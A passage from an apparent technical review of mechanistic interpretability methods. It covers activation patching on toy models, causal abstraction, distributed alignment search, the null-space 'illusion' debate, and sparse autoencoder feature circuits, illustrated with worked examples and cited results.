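| Patch $m$ from $(1,1)$ into $(0,1)$ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| On $(1,0)$, switch $b$ on at the MLP's input with $e$ held at 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The test at the input isn't enough to identify the model, since the gating model also gives 4. That takes the second and third experiments together.

The intervention must switch $b$ on while leaving $e$ at 0. If the researcher switched $b$ on before the earlier layer of the copying model, that layer would set $e$ to 1 and the logit difference would be 4 again. Patching the MLP's whole input from the $(1,1)$ run would also fail, because it would set both $b$ and $e$ to 1.

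In a real transformer, $b$ and $e$ are not labelled. A researcher might estimate the direction for $b$ by subtracting the MLP's input on $(1,0)$ from its input on $(1,1)$, but in the copying model this difference also contains $e$. Subtracting the input on $(0,0)$ from the input on $(0,1)$ is safer, because $e$ is 0 in both. In the agreement example, the researcher would measure the difference between plural and singular on nouns that are not the subject. The estimate would still be wrong if the model encoded number differently for subjects and other nouns.

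In normal use, the copying model never has $a=b=1$ and $e=0$ at the same time, and a real MLP might respond unusually to that combination. Even with careful measurement, a failed test (a logit difference of 0) could then mean either that the MLP only relays the value or that the intervention put it in a state where it doesn't work properly.

### The objection from causal abstraction

One might object that two or three patches are too few to support an explanation. With enough well-chosen patches, a researcher can test a whole algorithm, including its intermediate variables. This is the idea of causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues propose in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

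The researcher first writes down a candidate algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for calculating each one from others, and then assigns each variable a separate part of the network. This assignment is called an alignment. To test it, the researcher uses interchange interventions, each of which copies the activations of one or more aligned parts from a run on a "source" input into a run on a "base" input. The researcher also makes the corresponding change in the algorithm, which ordinary activation patching does not involve, and compares the algorithm's output with the network's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions on which the two outputs agree.

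Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the results. In the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". In the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the first pair doesn't match. If the algorithm's first variable takes its value from the source, neither pair counts as matching, so the answer changes to "true". If the network implements the algorithm, patching the neurons aligned with that variable should change its answer too. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 interventions on one intermediate variable and 531,441 on both variables with a separate source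 for each. The researchers built a network by hand that gives the same answer as the algorithm under all of these interventions.

The objection is partly right. In the toy example, suppose the algorithm has one intermediate variable, "$a$ and $b$", aligned with the MLP's output. The computing and copying models match the algorithm on all 16 combinations of base and source. The gating model matches it on only 12 (75%), because it fails whenever the source has $b=1$ and the two inputs differ in $a$. If the intermediate variable is instead $b$, which the algorithm combines with $a$ afterwards, the gating model scores 100% and the other two score 75%. So interchange interventions can determine which of these variables the MLP's output represents, provided that the researcher has the right candidates and inputs that distinguish them.

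They can even express the test that separates computing from copying, in which $b$ and $e$ take their values from different sources. But examining the MLP's input introduces a new ambiguity. In the computing model, the MLP reads only the sum $a+b$. If the researcher treats this sum as one variable at the MLP's input and patches it from source to base, leaving $a-b$ unchanged, the MLP outputs 1 exactly when $a$ and $b$ are both 1 in the source. If the alignment maps a sum of 2 to "both" and a sum of 0 or 1 to "not both", the accuracy is 100%.

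By this test, the variable "$a$ and $b$" is present at the MLP's input, before the MLP has computed it. The alignment is correct, because the sum does play that causal role in the network. But perfect accuracy at a location doesn't show that earlier components computed the variable.

### How many explanations fit one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined how far such tests narrow down the explanation in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by computing "$a$ or $b$, but not both", or by computing "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$".

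They first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and could label the neurons of each one with logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways. They then started with two candidate algorithms instead, and used interchange interventions to search for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fitted, with 159 perfect mappings in total.

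Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

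The circuit counts rest on a lenient test, since an isolated circuit only has to give the right outputs. The 159 mappings are more worrying because they passed interchange interventions. Having several mappings may sometimes be harmless. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but in the copying model "$a$ and $b$" is at both $e$ and $m$. That reasoning doesn't apply when two different algorithms both fit the same network perfectly.

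A network with two binary inputs and one task also gives the tests little evidence for telling circuits apart, and language models may be different. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

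*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a researcher may use any invertible map to align activations with an algorithm's variables, then every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task. The theorem needs a few assumptions, chiefly that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some activation that produces it. Roughly speaking, the map can then recover the input from the activations, compute the variable that the researcher attributes to the network, and select an activation that leads to the required output.

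This also happens in practice. Non-linear maps trained to align a simple algorithm for the IOI task with Pythia models reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, the accuracy came close to 100% only in the fully trained model and roughly followed the model's own performance during training. That is a good reason to require linear maps, but doing so assumes something about how models encode concepts, and it would not have ruled out the alignment with $a+b$ in the toy example, which was also linear.

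In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is worthless. They compare two circuits for hierarchical equality. One works as described above. The other computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. It also compares the first pair but never uses the result. Ordinary patching distinguishes the circuits, because changing the result of the first comparison affects only the circuit that uses it. But if the researcher may rewrite a circuit's functions as well as replace its values, a suitable change of variables turns one circuit into the other. In their view, the second circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but saying so explains little.

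They also want a good explanation to predict what the system will do on new inputs. A child who judges pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by the natural algorithm should also be able to judge pairs of arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. A contrived alignment gives no such prediction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes a similar position. It treats causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation, but holds that other frameworks have to complement it.

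Prediction seems a sensible way to choose between alignments. It also helps with confounds, since an MLP that detects a final "s" rather than plurality will fail on "children". But prediction can't distinguish the computing model from the copying model, because the two give the same output on every input. Only an intervention below the MLP's output can tell them apart.

### Hard cases for the definition of "compute"

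So far the toy models have been easy to classify, but other cases depend on what counts as already available at a component's input.

Whether the MLP in the computing model counts as computing "$a$ and $b$" depends on the version of the linear standard. A linear classifier can identify "$a$ and $b$" without error by checking whether $a+b$ exceeds 1.5, so the measure that Hewitt and colleagues use, applied with linear classifiers, would class this MLP as a relay that computes nothing. A linear regression, which has to output the value itself, does worse. If all four inputs are equally common, its best prediction is $(a+b)/2 - 1/4$, which accounts for two thirds of the variance. Regression is the better standard here because later components begin by taking weighted sums, and no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ (plus a constant) equals 1 on $(1,1)$ and 0 on the other inputs. Producing those values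 requires a threshold, which the MLP applies.

A component can get a high patching score by amplifying a value it did not compute. Suppose an MLP receives a value $c$ at strength 0.1 and adds another 0.9 in the same direction. If the logit difference is proportional to the total strength, patching the MLP's output restores 90% of the difference. But $c$ was already fully available at the MLP's input, since a linear reader could recover it there by multiplying by ten.

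Interference changes the answer. Let the MLP's reading be $r = 0.1c + n$, where $c$ is 0 or 1 and $n$ is 0.04 or −0.04, all equally likely and independent. A linear function of $r$ now accounts for only 61% of the variance of $c$. Two neurons can recover all of it:

$$c = \frac{ReLU(r-0.04) - ReLU(r-0.06)}{0.02}.$$

Reporting both percentages, 61% before this MLP and 100% after it, is more informative than saying that the MLP merely relays $c$ or that it computes $c$ from scratch, because either description would be misleading.

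**Redundant recomputation.** Suppose an earlier layer writes $e$ = "$a$ and $b$" to the residual stream, but the MLP ignores $e$ and works out the same value again from $a$ and $b$. The MLP doesn't compute the value under the definition, because the value was already available. It doesn't relay the value either, because its output doesn't depend on $e$. Yet it passes the test at the input, because switching $b$ on with $e$ held at 0 still gives 4. It seems best to call this recomputing, and to separate the question of whether the value is new to the model at this point from the question of how the component obtains it. Someone monitoring the model for the value could read it from the earlier layer, but deleting $e$ to remove the value would have no effect on the MLP.

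The computation of a concept can be spread over several parts of a model. For example, XOR can be written as $a + b - 2m$, where $m$ is "$a$ and $b$". Suppose an MLP outputs $m$, and the logit difference is $4(a+b-2m)$. Before the MLP, a linear regression on $a$ and $b$ accounts for none of the variance of XOR. After the MLP adds $m$ to the residual stream, a regression on $a$, $b$ and $m$ accounts for all of the variance. The MLP makes XOR linearly available, but it outputs only $m$, which by itself accounts for a third of the variance.

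In this model, patching the MLP's output from $(1,0)$ into $(1,1)$ raises the logit difference from 0 to 8. The clean value is 4, so the recovery is 200%. Patching the same output into $(0,0)$ changes nothing, so the recovery is 0%. The MLP computes "$a$ and $b$", and XOR appears only in the logits, which add this output to $a$ and $b$.

No single component computes XOR here, although the MLP and the final sum do so together. Similarly, when a concept becomes slightly more readable at each of five layers, no single layer computes it. The definition applies to any part of a network with a clear input and output, so a researcher can treat the five layers as one block and ask whether the block computes the concept. This gives a less precise location. The researcher also has to patch the block as a whole, because the recoveries from its separate layers need not add up to the recovery from all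 five.

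## Patching one direction inside a component

A researcher who wants to know which part of an activation had the effect can patch less of it. The smallest such patch replaces only the activation's projection on a single direction. Let $v$ be a vector of length 1, $a$ the activation in the run that receives the patch, and $a'$ the activation in the other run. Then

$$a_{patched} = a + (v\cdot a' - v\cdot a)\,v.$$

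The number $v\cdot a$ measures how far the activation $a$ extends along $v$. The patch replaces this number with its value from the other run and leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. Patching a subspace with several dimensions does the same for each vector in an orthonormal basis of that subspace.

In the agreement example, $v$ might be the difference between the MLP's average outputs for plural and singular subjects, scaled to length 1. If patching along $v$ moves the model from "is" to "are", the effect came through this one coordinate, and any other differences between "key" and "keys" in the MLP's output weren't needed. This result would be much better evidence than a patch of the whole MLP that the model uses a particular feature (claim 3), although there are infinitely many directions to choose from.

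### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, proposed learning the direction by gradient descent. They call the method distributed alignment search (DAS). A tiny network shows why they don't simply patch neurons. It receives two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1, and has to decide whether both are 1:

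$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q, \qquad output = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8.$$

A positive output means "true". Suppose a researcher thinks that $h_1$ stands for $p$, and patches it from the input (1,1) into a run on (0,1). If the researcher is right, the answer should change to "true". But the output is $0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$, which still means "false". The weights have rotated the inputs by 20 degrees, so both neurons mix $p$ with $q$. If the researcher undoes the rotation, patches the coordinate for $p$ and rotates back, the output is 0.08 and the answer changes to "true".

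DAS has to learn this rotation, as follows:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm with an intermediate variable, chooses a place in the network, and decides how many dimensions to give the variable.
2. For each pair of a base and a source input, the algorithm supplies the output that the network ought to give if the variable took its value from the source.
3. The program multiplies both activations by an orthogonal matrix $R$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, undoes $R$ and completes the run.
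4. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ so that the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.

This replaces testing candidate mappings one by one, which Méloux and colleagues note can take a lot of computation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that the transformed activation can also include a leftover subspace for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. A later version of the method, Boundless DAS, learns the number of dimensions along with the rotation, according to *Interpretability at Scale* (2023).

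The score is again the interchange intervention accuracy. On the hierarchical equality task, DAS found a perfect alignment between a small trained network and the algorithm that compares each pair separately. The best alignment with groups of neurons scored only 73%. (These scores are for the data on which DAS learned the rotation.)

Geiger and colleagues' second experiment showed that a perfect score doesn't settle what a subspace represents. They took a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, where the two sentences differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace in layer 9 that scored 100% for the variable "the first word entails the second". They then searched for smaller parts of that subspace and found that it split almost perfectly (97–98%) into the identities of the two words. The subspace therefore encoded the two words, and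 some later part of the network still had to compute the relation between them. The same test on the equality network scored about 51%, close to chance, so that network did seem to represent equality itself. The BERT result shows that the problem with the sum $a+b$ in the toy models also occurs in a trained language model, and that searching for smaller parts of a subspace is a practical way to detect it.

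### A patch that works through an unused path

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction that changes the output in the intended way when patched. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that such a direction may have no role in the model's normal computation.

Their toy network turns a number $x$ into three hidden units, $(x, 0, x)$, and adds them up with weights $(0, 2, 1)$. The output is therefore $0\cdot x + 2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot x = x$. The third unit carries the value to the output. The first unit also equals $x$, but it is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The second unit could affect the output, but it is dormant because it is always 0.

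Now patch from an input $x'$ into a run on $x$ along the direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The projections are $x'/\sqrt2$ and $x/\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $(x'-x)/2$ to each of the first two units. The output becomes

$$0\cdot\frac{x+x'}{2} + 2\cdot\frac{x'-x}{2} + 1\cdot x = x'.$$

With $x=1$ and $x'=5$, the possible patches compare like this:

| What the researcher patches | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
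|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The first two units, whole | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along $v$ has the same effect on the output as patching the unit that carries the value, even though it never touches that unit. Yet patching both of the units that make up $v$ does not change the output. The patch along $v$ takes the difference in the disconnected unit's value between the two inputs and writes half of it to the dormant unit, giving that unit a value that no input would produce.

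The same thing can happen in the hidden layer of an MLP. Any direction that the output matrix $W_{out}$ maps to zero lies in its null space, and changes along it have no effect on the rest of the model. If $v$ combines a null-space direction $d$ with a dormant direction $u$ in equal parts, patching along $v$ changes the MLP's output by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(d\cdot a' - d\cdot a)\,W_{out}u.$$

The null-space part determines how large the change is, and the dormant part determines what it does.

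### The case in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for a real example in the IOI circuit, where S-inhibition heads send the name movers information about which name to avoid, mainly its position. They chose the layer 8 MLP at the last token. It sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Its output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so the matrix's null space takes up at least three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions.

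They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names in the opening clause ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary"). A successful patch of the position information should make the name movers attend to the wrong name. They used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's hidden layer and another in the residual stream just after the MLP, and tested both on sentences with new names, objects and templates. In the table, a fall of 100% in the logit difference means the two names have equal logits on average, and a larger fall means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

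| What the researchers patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden layer, whole | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, null-space part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, whole | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, direction without its "null-space" part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

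Patching a single direction in the MLP removed almost half of the logit difference, while patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. The direction lost most of its effect without its null-space part, which can't affect anything by itself. The details also fit the toy example well. The two parts of the direction had similar lengths (0.65 and 0.75), and the null-space part distinguished the two name orders much more clearly than the other part. The MLP's output normally depended only weakly on the order of the names, but it depended strongly on the order after the patch. A search for 100-dimensional subspaces gave much the same result.

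The residual stream direction behaved differently. Every part of the residual stream can affect some later component, so for this direction the researchers defined the "null space" as the part that doesn't affect where the three name movers attend. Removing that part made little difference. The researchers also calculated, without DAS, the direction that most changes the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also found that the S-inhibition heads write to the learned direction, as expected from the circuit.

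This contrast arises because the residual stream contains everything that earlier components have written at the last position, so a patch there replaces the real signal. A patch in the MLP adds a competing signal but leaves the real one in place, because the real one goes around the MLP.

Makelov and colleagues expect most MLPs between two communicating components to contain a direction like this. Some combination of neurons can write to almost any direction in the residual stream, and the hidden layer usually retains enough information about its input, even within the null space, to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Neither condition requires the MLP to have learned anything about the task. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with a stronger effect.

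They also offer an explanation for Hase and colleagues' finding that facts can be edited in layers where tracing doesn't locate them. ROME edits a fact by adding a matrix $\alpha\beta^T$ to $W_{out}$, which adds $(\beta\cdot a)\,\alpha$ to the MLP's output. A patch along one direction adds something very similar. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they could closely imitate ROME's edits by intervening on one direction, but this almost completely stopped working when they removed the direction's null-space part. So an edit can succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

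### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They consider such directions normal in distributed representations, where one variable is spread over many neurons. Real activations vary in many directions, some of which lie partly in the null space of the weights that follow, so a valid direction may also have a null-space part.

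They demonstrate this with the toy network. The direction $(0,0,1)$ is the unit that carries the value, so it is genuine, not an illusion. But it fails the null-space test, because putting its part outside the null space, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, into the patching formula gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, or only 20% of the effect.

The 20% figure comes from using $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ without rescaling it, although this vector is shorter than 1 and the patching formula requires a unit vector. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it would make the loss even larger, but in the toy, rescaling gives an output of exactly 5, so the loss disappears. The loss also disappears for the illusory direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, because its part outside the null space points the same way. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine one. With or without rescaling, the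 null-space test can't identify the genuine direction in the toy, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point.

They also note that, in a rotated set of axes, the toy network computes $x - x + x$, with the value on three channels, two of which cancel. The "illusory" direction is then one of the channels. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy, but reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream's. They admit that the MLP might contain two subspaces that carry the position and cancel out, but consider this unlikely, especially since the effect appears with random weights.

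Wu and colleagues interpret a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They object that the logit difference can fall by a large fraction without changing the model's behaviour. For example, if the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the behaviour stays the same. This is true, but GPT-2 usually favours the right name strongly on this task. A fall of 46.7% from its usual logit difference would reduce the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

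A low flip rate can also mislead. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 scored 70% and one in that layer's attention output scored 48%, but every individual attention head in the layer scored 0%. They conclude that the position information is spread across the heads. That may be right, in which case naming individual heads splits up a single feature. But a head can supply part of a signal without flipping any answers on its own, so the zeros don't show that individual heads contribute nothing.

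Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual recall experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Each direction only has to make the model return the other prompt's answer, and there is no reason to expect it to work for any other fact. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones. This objection doesn't apply to the comparison with ROME, because that comparison started from ROME's edits rather than these directions.

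Makelov and colleagues seem right that a patch along a direction can change the output as predicted even though the component normally has no such effect. The result with random weights is hard to explain in any other way. Wu and colleagues seem right that a large null-space part doesn't prove a direction is spurious, though it is a reason to look at what the whole component does and where the signal normally travels. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether MLPs and heads are the right units for an explanation. If they aren't, "the MLP doesn't use this direction" is less meaningful than it sounds.

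### Alignment maps that can fit anything

DAS can be misled even though it is restricted to rotations. Geiger and colleagues tried it on untrained networks that performed at chance on the equality task. DAS couldn't raise the accuracy in small networks. It could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input, because there was more random structure to search.

The problem gets far worse when the map can be any invertible function. Sutter and colleagues proved that such a map can align a network with any algorithm for its task, and their experiments on the equality task show this effect. They compared three kinds of map: one that matches variables to individual neurons, a rotation as in DAS, and a reversible neural network. With rotations, alignment was good in the first hidden layer and much worse by the third, which seems to show where the network represents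 equality. With the reversible network, alignment was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in an untrained network.

In language models, the problem also occurs with trained weights. The two smallest Pythia models tested, with 31 million and 70 million parameters, never learn the IOI task, but the flexible maps could align them with an algorithm for it even after full training. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage. In these cases the map must be performing computation that the researcher would like to attribute to the model.

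One limit is that none of the maps got far above 50% for an algorithm that stores the first object and does everything else in one step. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map still being too small, since the information seemed to be there. The theorem also doesn't establish whether one can learn a suitable map from limited data, or whether it would work on new inputs. Testing on new inputs is therefore worthwhile but not sufficient, because the maps for untrained models passed such a test.

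### Checks on a claim about a direction

A convincing claim that a model uses a particular direction now needs more than a high patching score. These papers suggest the following checks:

- Learn the direction from many pairs of prompts and test it on new words and templates.
- Patch the whole component as well. If the direction has a large effect and the component has none, the patch may be using a dormant pathway.
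- In an MLP's hidden layer, patch the direction without its null-space part. A large loss is a warning, though not a verdict.
- Repeat the search with random weights, and report how flexible the alignment map is.
- Prefer the residual stream to an MLP's hidden layer, where the real signal can bypass the patch.
- Find out which components write to the direction and which ones read it, and compare it with a direction obtained by some other method.
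- Search for smaller parts of the subspace that stand for the inputs to the concept, as Geiger and colleagues did with word identities.

Together, these can provide good support for claim 3. They provide less support for claim 4, because patching a direction in the MLP's output still can't distinguish the copying model from the computing model. DAS also requires the researcher to specify a variable, so it can't find a feature the researcher hasn't thought of, whereas sparse autoencoders learn candidate directions without a specified variable.

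## Patching sparse autoencoder features

A researcher can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) once on activations from one place in the model, then patch any of its thousands of latents to study any behaviour that depends on that place. Working out what a latent represents is much harder, and most objections to the method concern this difficulty.

### Encoding, changing one latent and decoding

An SAE has two halves. The encoder calculates how strongly each latent responds to an activation $a$, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions in proportion to those strengths:

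$$f = ReLU\big(W_{enc}(a-b) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat a = b + \sum_j f_j v_j.$$

Here $f_j$ is the strength of latent $j$, which is never negative, $v_j$ is its direction, a vector of length 1, and $b$ and $b_{enc}$ are learned constants. There are usually several times as many latents as dimensions in $a$. Training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j.$$

The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises active latents, so most latents are 0 on any given token. Newer variants get sparsity in other ways. For example, a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ strongest latents and sets the rest to 0.

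The reconstruction is not exact. The part of the activation that it misses is the error term, $\epsilon = a - \hat a$. To patch latent $i$ from a clean run into a corrupted one, the researcher does the following:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, encode the activation and save the latent's strength, $f_i'$.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, encode the activation at the same place and calculate its error term.
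3. Replace $f_i$ with $f_i'$, leave the other latents alone, decode, and add the error term back.
4. Put the result into the model and let the run continue.

Because the error term goes back in, everything cancels except the change in one latent:

$$a_{patched} = a + (f_i' - f_i)\,v_i.$$

Patching a sparse autoencoder latent is almost the same as patching along its direction $v_i$, except that the encoder determines the size of the change. A directional patch instead uses the projection of the activation on $v_i$, which also includes contributions from other latents whose directions overlap with $v_i$.

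For example, suppose the activation has three coordinates and the SAE has two latents, with directions $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. Their strengths are the ReLU of the first and second coordinates, respectively, and the constants are 0, so the third coordinate is always in the error term. The activation is $(0,2,-1)$ on "The key to the cabinet" (the corrupted run) and $(3,2,1)$ on "The keys to the cabinet" (the clean run). The logit difference between "are" and "is" equals $2a_1 + 2a_3$, which is −2 in the corrupted run and 8 in the clean run.

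| What the researcher does in the corrupted run | Activation | Logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 2, −1) | −2 | 0% |
| Patches latent 1 and keeps the error term | (3, 2, −1) | 4 | 60% |
| Patches latent 1 and drops the error term | (3, 2, 0) | 6 | 80% |
| Changes no latent and drops the error term | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 20% |
| Patches only the error term | (0, 2, 1) | 2 | 40% |

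Patching latent 1 accounts for a recovery of 60%. Dropping the error term raises the score to 80%, because the third coordinate moves from −1 to 0, which has nothing to do with latent 1. Dropping the error term alone, without changing any latent, would give a recovery of 20%. In this example the 20% can be subtracted, but only because the logit difference is linear in the activation. In a real transformer, the later layers would be responding to an activation that the model never produced, and the effect of patching the latent might not be separable from the effect of dropping the error term.

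### Sparse feature circuits for subject–verb agreement

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, extended this from single latents to whole circuits. Their main test was subject–verb agreement, in four versions:

| Structure | Example prompt | Verb forms compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
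| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | do / does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

The prompts in each contrast pair differ only in the number of the subject. The researchers studied Pythia 70M, using SAEs they trained themselves, and Gemma 2 2B, using the public Gemma Scope SAEs. Each layer had separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The nodes of a circuit are latents and error terms at particular positions in the prompt, so the part of the activation that the SAEs miss remains in the analysis.

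Marks and colleagues scored each node by the effect of patching it, which they estimated using integrated gradients with ten steps. Plain attribution patching underestimated the effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They averaged each node's score over many pairs and kept the nodes whose average exceeded a threshold in either direction. They then scored the connections between these nodes in a similar way.

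To test a circuit $C$ on new pairs, they set every node outside it to its average value at that position. Circuit faithfulness is then

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m(C)$ is the metric with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ is the metric for the full model and $m(\emptyset)$ is the metric with every node averaged. About 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour in Pythia and about 500 did so in Gemma. When Marks and colleagues built circuits from "neurons" instead, they needed about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half of it.

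These figures make the latents look better than they are. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation, including the residual stream, whose axes have no special status. Later results on the same task are much better for neurons in the usual sense, those inside the MLP. Also, an error term counts as one node even though it is a whole vector. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and repeated the test without error terms. Removing the error terms in the residual stream badly damaged the model's performance, while removing those of the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. They also evaluated only the later two thirds of each circuit, because early nodes tend to respond to specific words that didn't recur in the test pairs.

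A reverse test gives better evidence for the latents. Ablating a few of the circuit's nodes destroyed the model's performance, even with all the error terms left in place. Getting the same effect with single coordinates required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. So the information in the error terms wasn't enough to do the task without those few latents.

The circuits also suggest how the models do the task. In prompts like "The girls that the teacher sees", some latents respond to the number of the main subject and others promote the matching verb form. A second pathway uses latents that detect the start and end of the relative clause to carry the number information to the end of the clause. Gemma also has latents that stay active from a singular or plural noun to the end of its phrase. Patching whole components can't give this kind of description. However, the researchers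 kept these circuits small enough to label by hand (86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma), and each had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the description may be right but leaves out about four fifths of the behaviour.

Latents can also reveal separate mechanisms behind what looks like one behaviour. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped text by what Pythia 70M had to predict, and built a circuit for each of thousands of groups. The circuit for one group, sequences that count upwards, contained general latents for "the next item in a sequence" and narrower ones that detect a pattern such as "A3 … A" and copy the 3.

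### Removing an unintended cue from a classifier

Labels are more convincing if people can use them for a practical task. Marks and colleagues tested this with SHIFT, a method in which a person reads the labels of the latents that a classifier relies on and deletes the latents they judge irrelevant to the classification.

They trained classifiers on the two language models' activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so nothing in the data indicated which distinction the classifier should learn. The circuit for the Pythia classifier had 67 latents, of which the researchers judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as those promoting female-associated words. For Gemma they rejected 43 of 46. They set these latents to 0, and in one version they then retrained the final linear layer on the same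 biased data. The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Same number of random latents removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
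| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

The gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. With retraining, SHIFT did as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, even though it used no balanced data.

The random baseline is less informative than it looks because its latents must have come from the whole dictionary, where few have anything to do with the classifier. If they had come from the circuit, picking 55 of its 67 latents at random would have removed most of the same ones that human judgement did. A stronger comparison used the balanced data to find the latents most responsible for the gender cue and removed the same number of those. This gave 88.5% accuracy on profession in Pythia and 80.8% in Gemma. Human judgement based on the labels did about as well in Pythia and slightly worse in Gemma,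 so the labels were evidently good enough for choosing which latents to remove. The experiment didn't address which component had computed gender.

### Chain-of-thought prompts and single-cell models

Later studies have applied latent patching beyond grammar, and their controls and error terms need a close look. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein asked whether worked reasoning in a prompt changes a model's internal computation. They gave Pythia 70M and Pythia 2.8B school-level maths problems, either alone or after three examples solved step by step. They then copied latents at the last token in layer 2 from the run with examples into the run without them, and measured the change in the log probability of the right answer.

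Patching the 20 latents that differed most between the runs had a mostly positive effect in the larger model and an unreliable one in the smaller model. But patching randomly chosen latents often helped the larger model more, and Chen and colleagues cite an improvement from 1.2 to 4.3. They conclude that useful information is spread over many moderately active latents, so choosing those with the biggest differences misses much of it.

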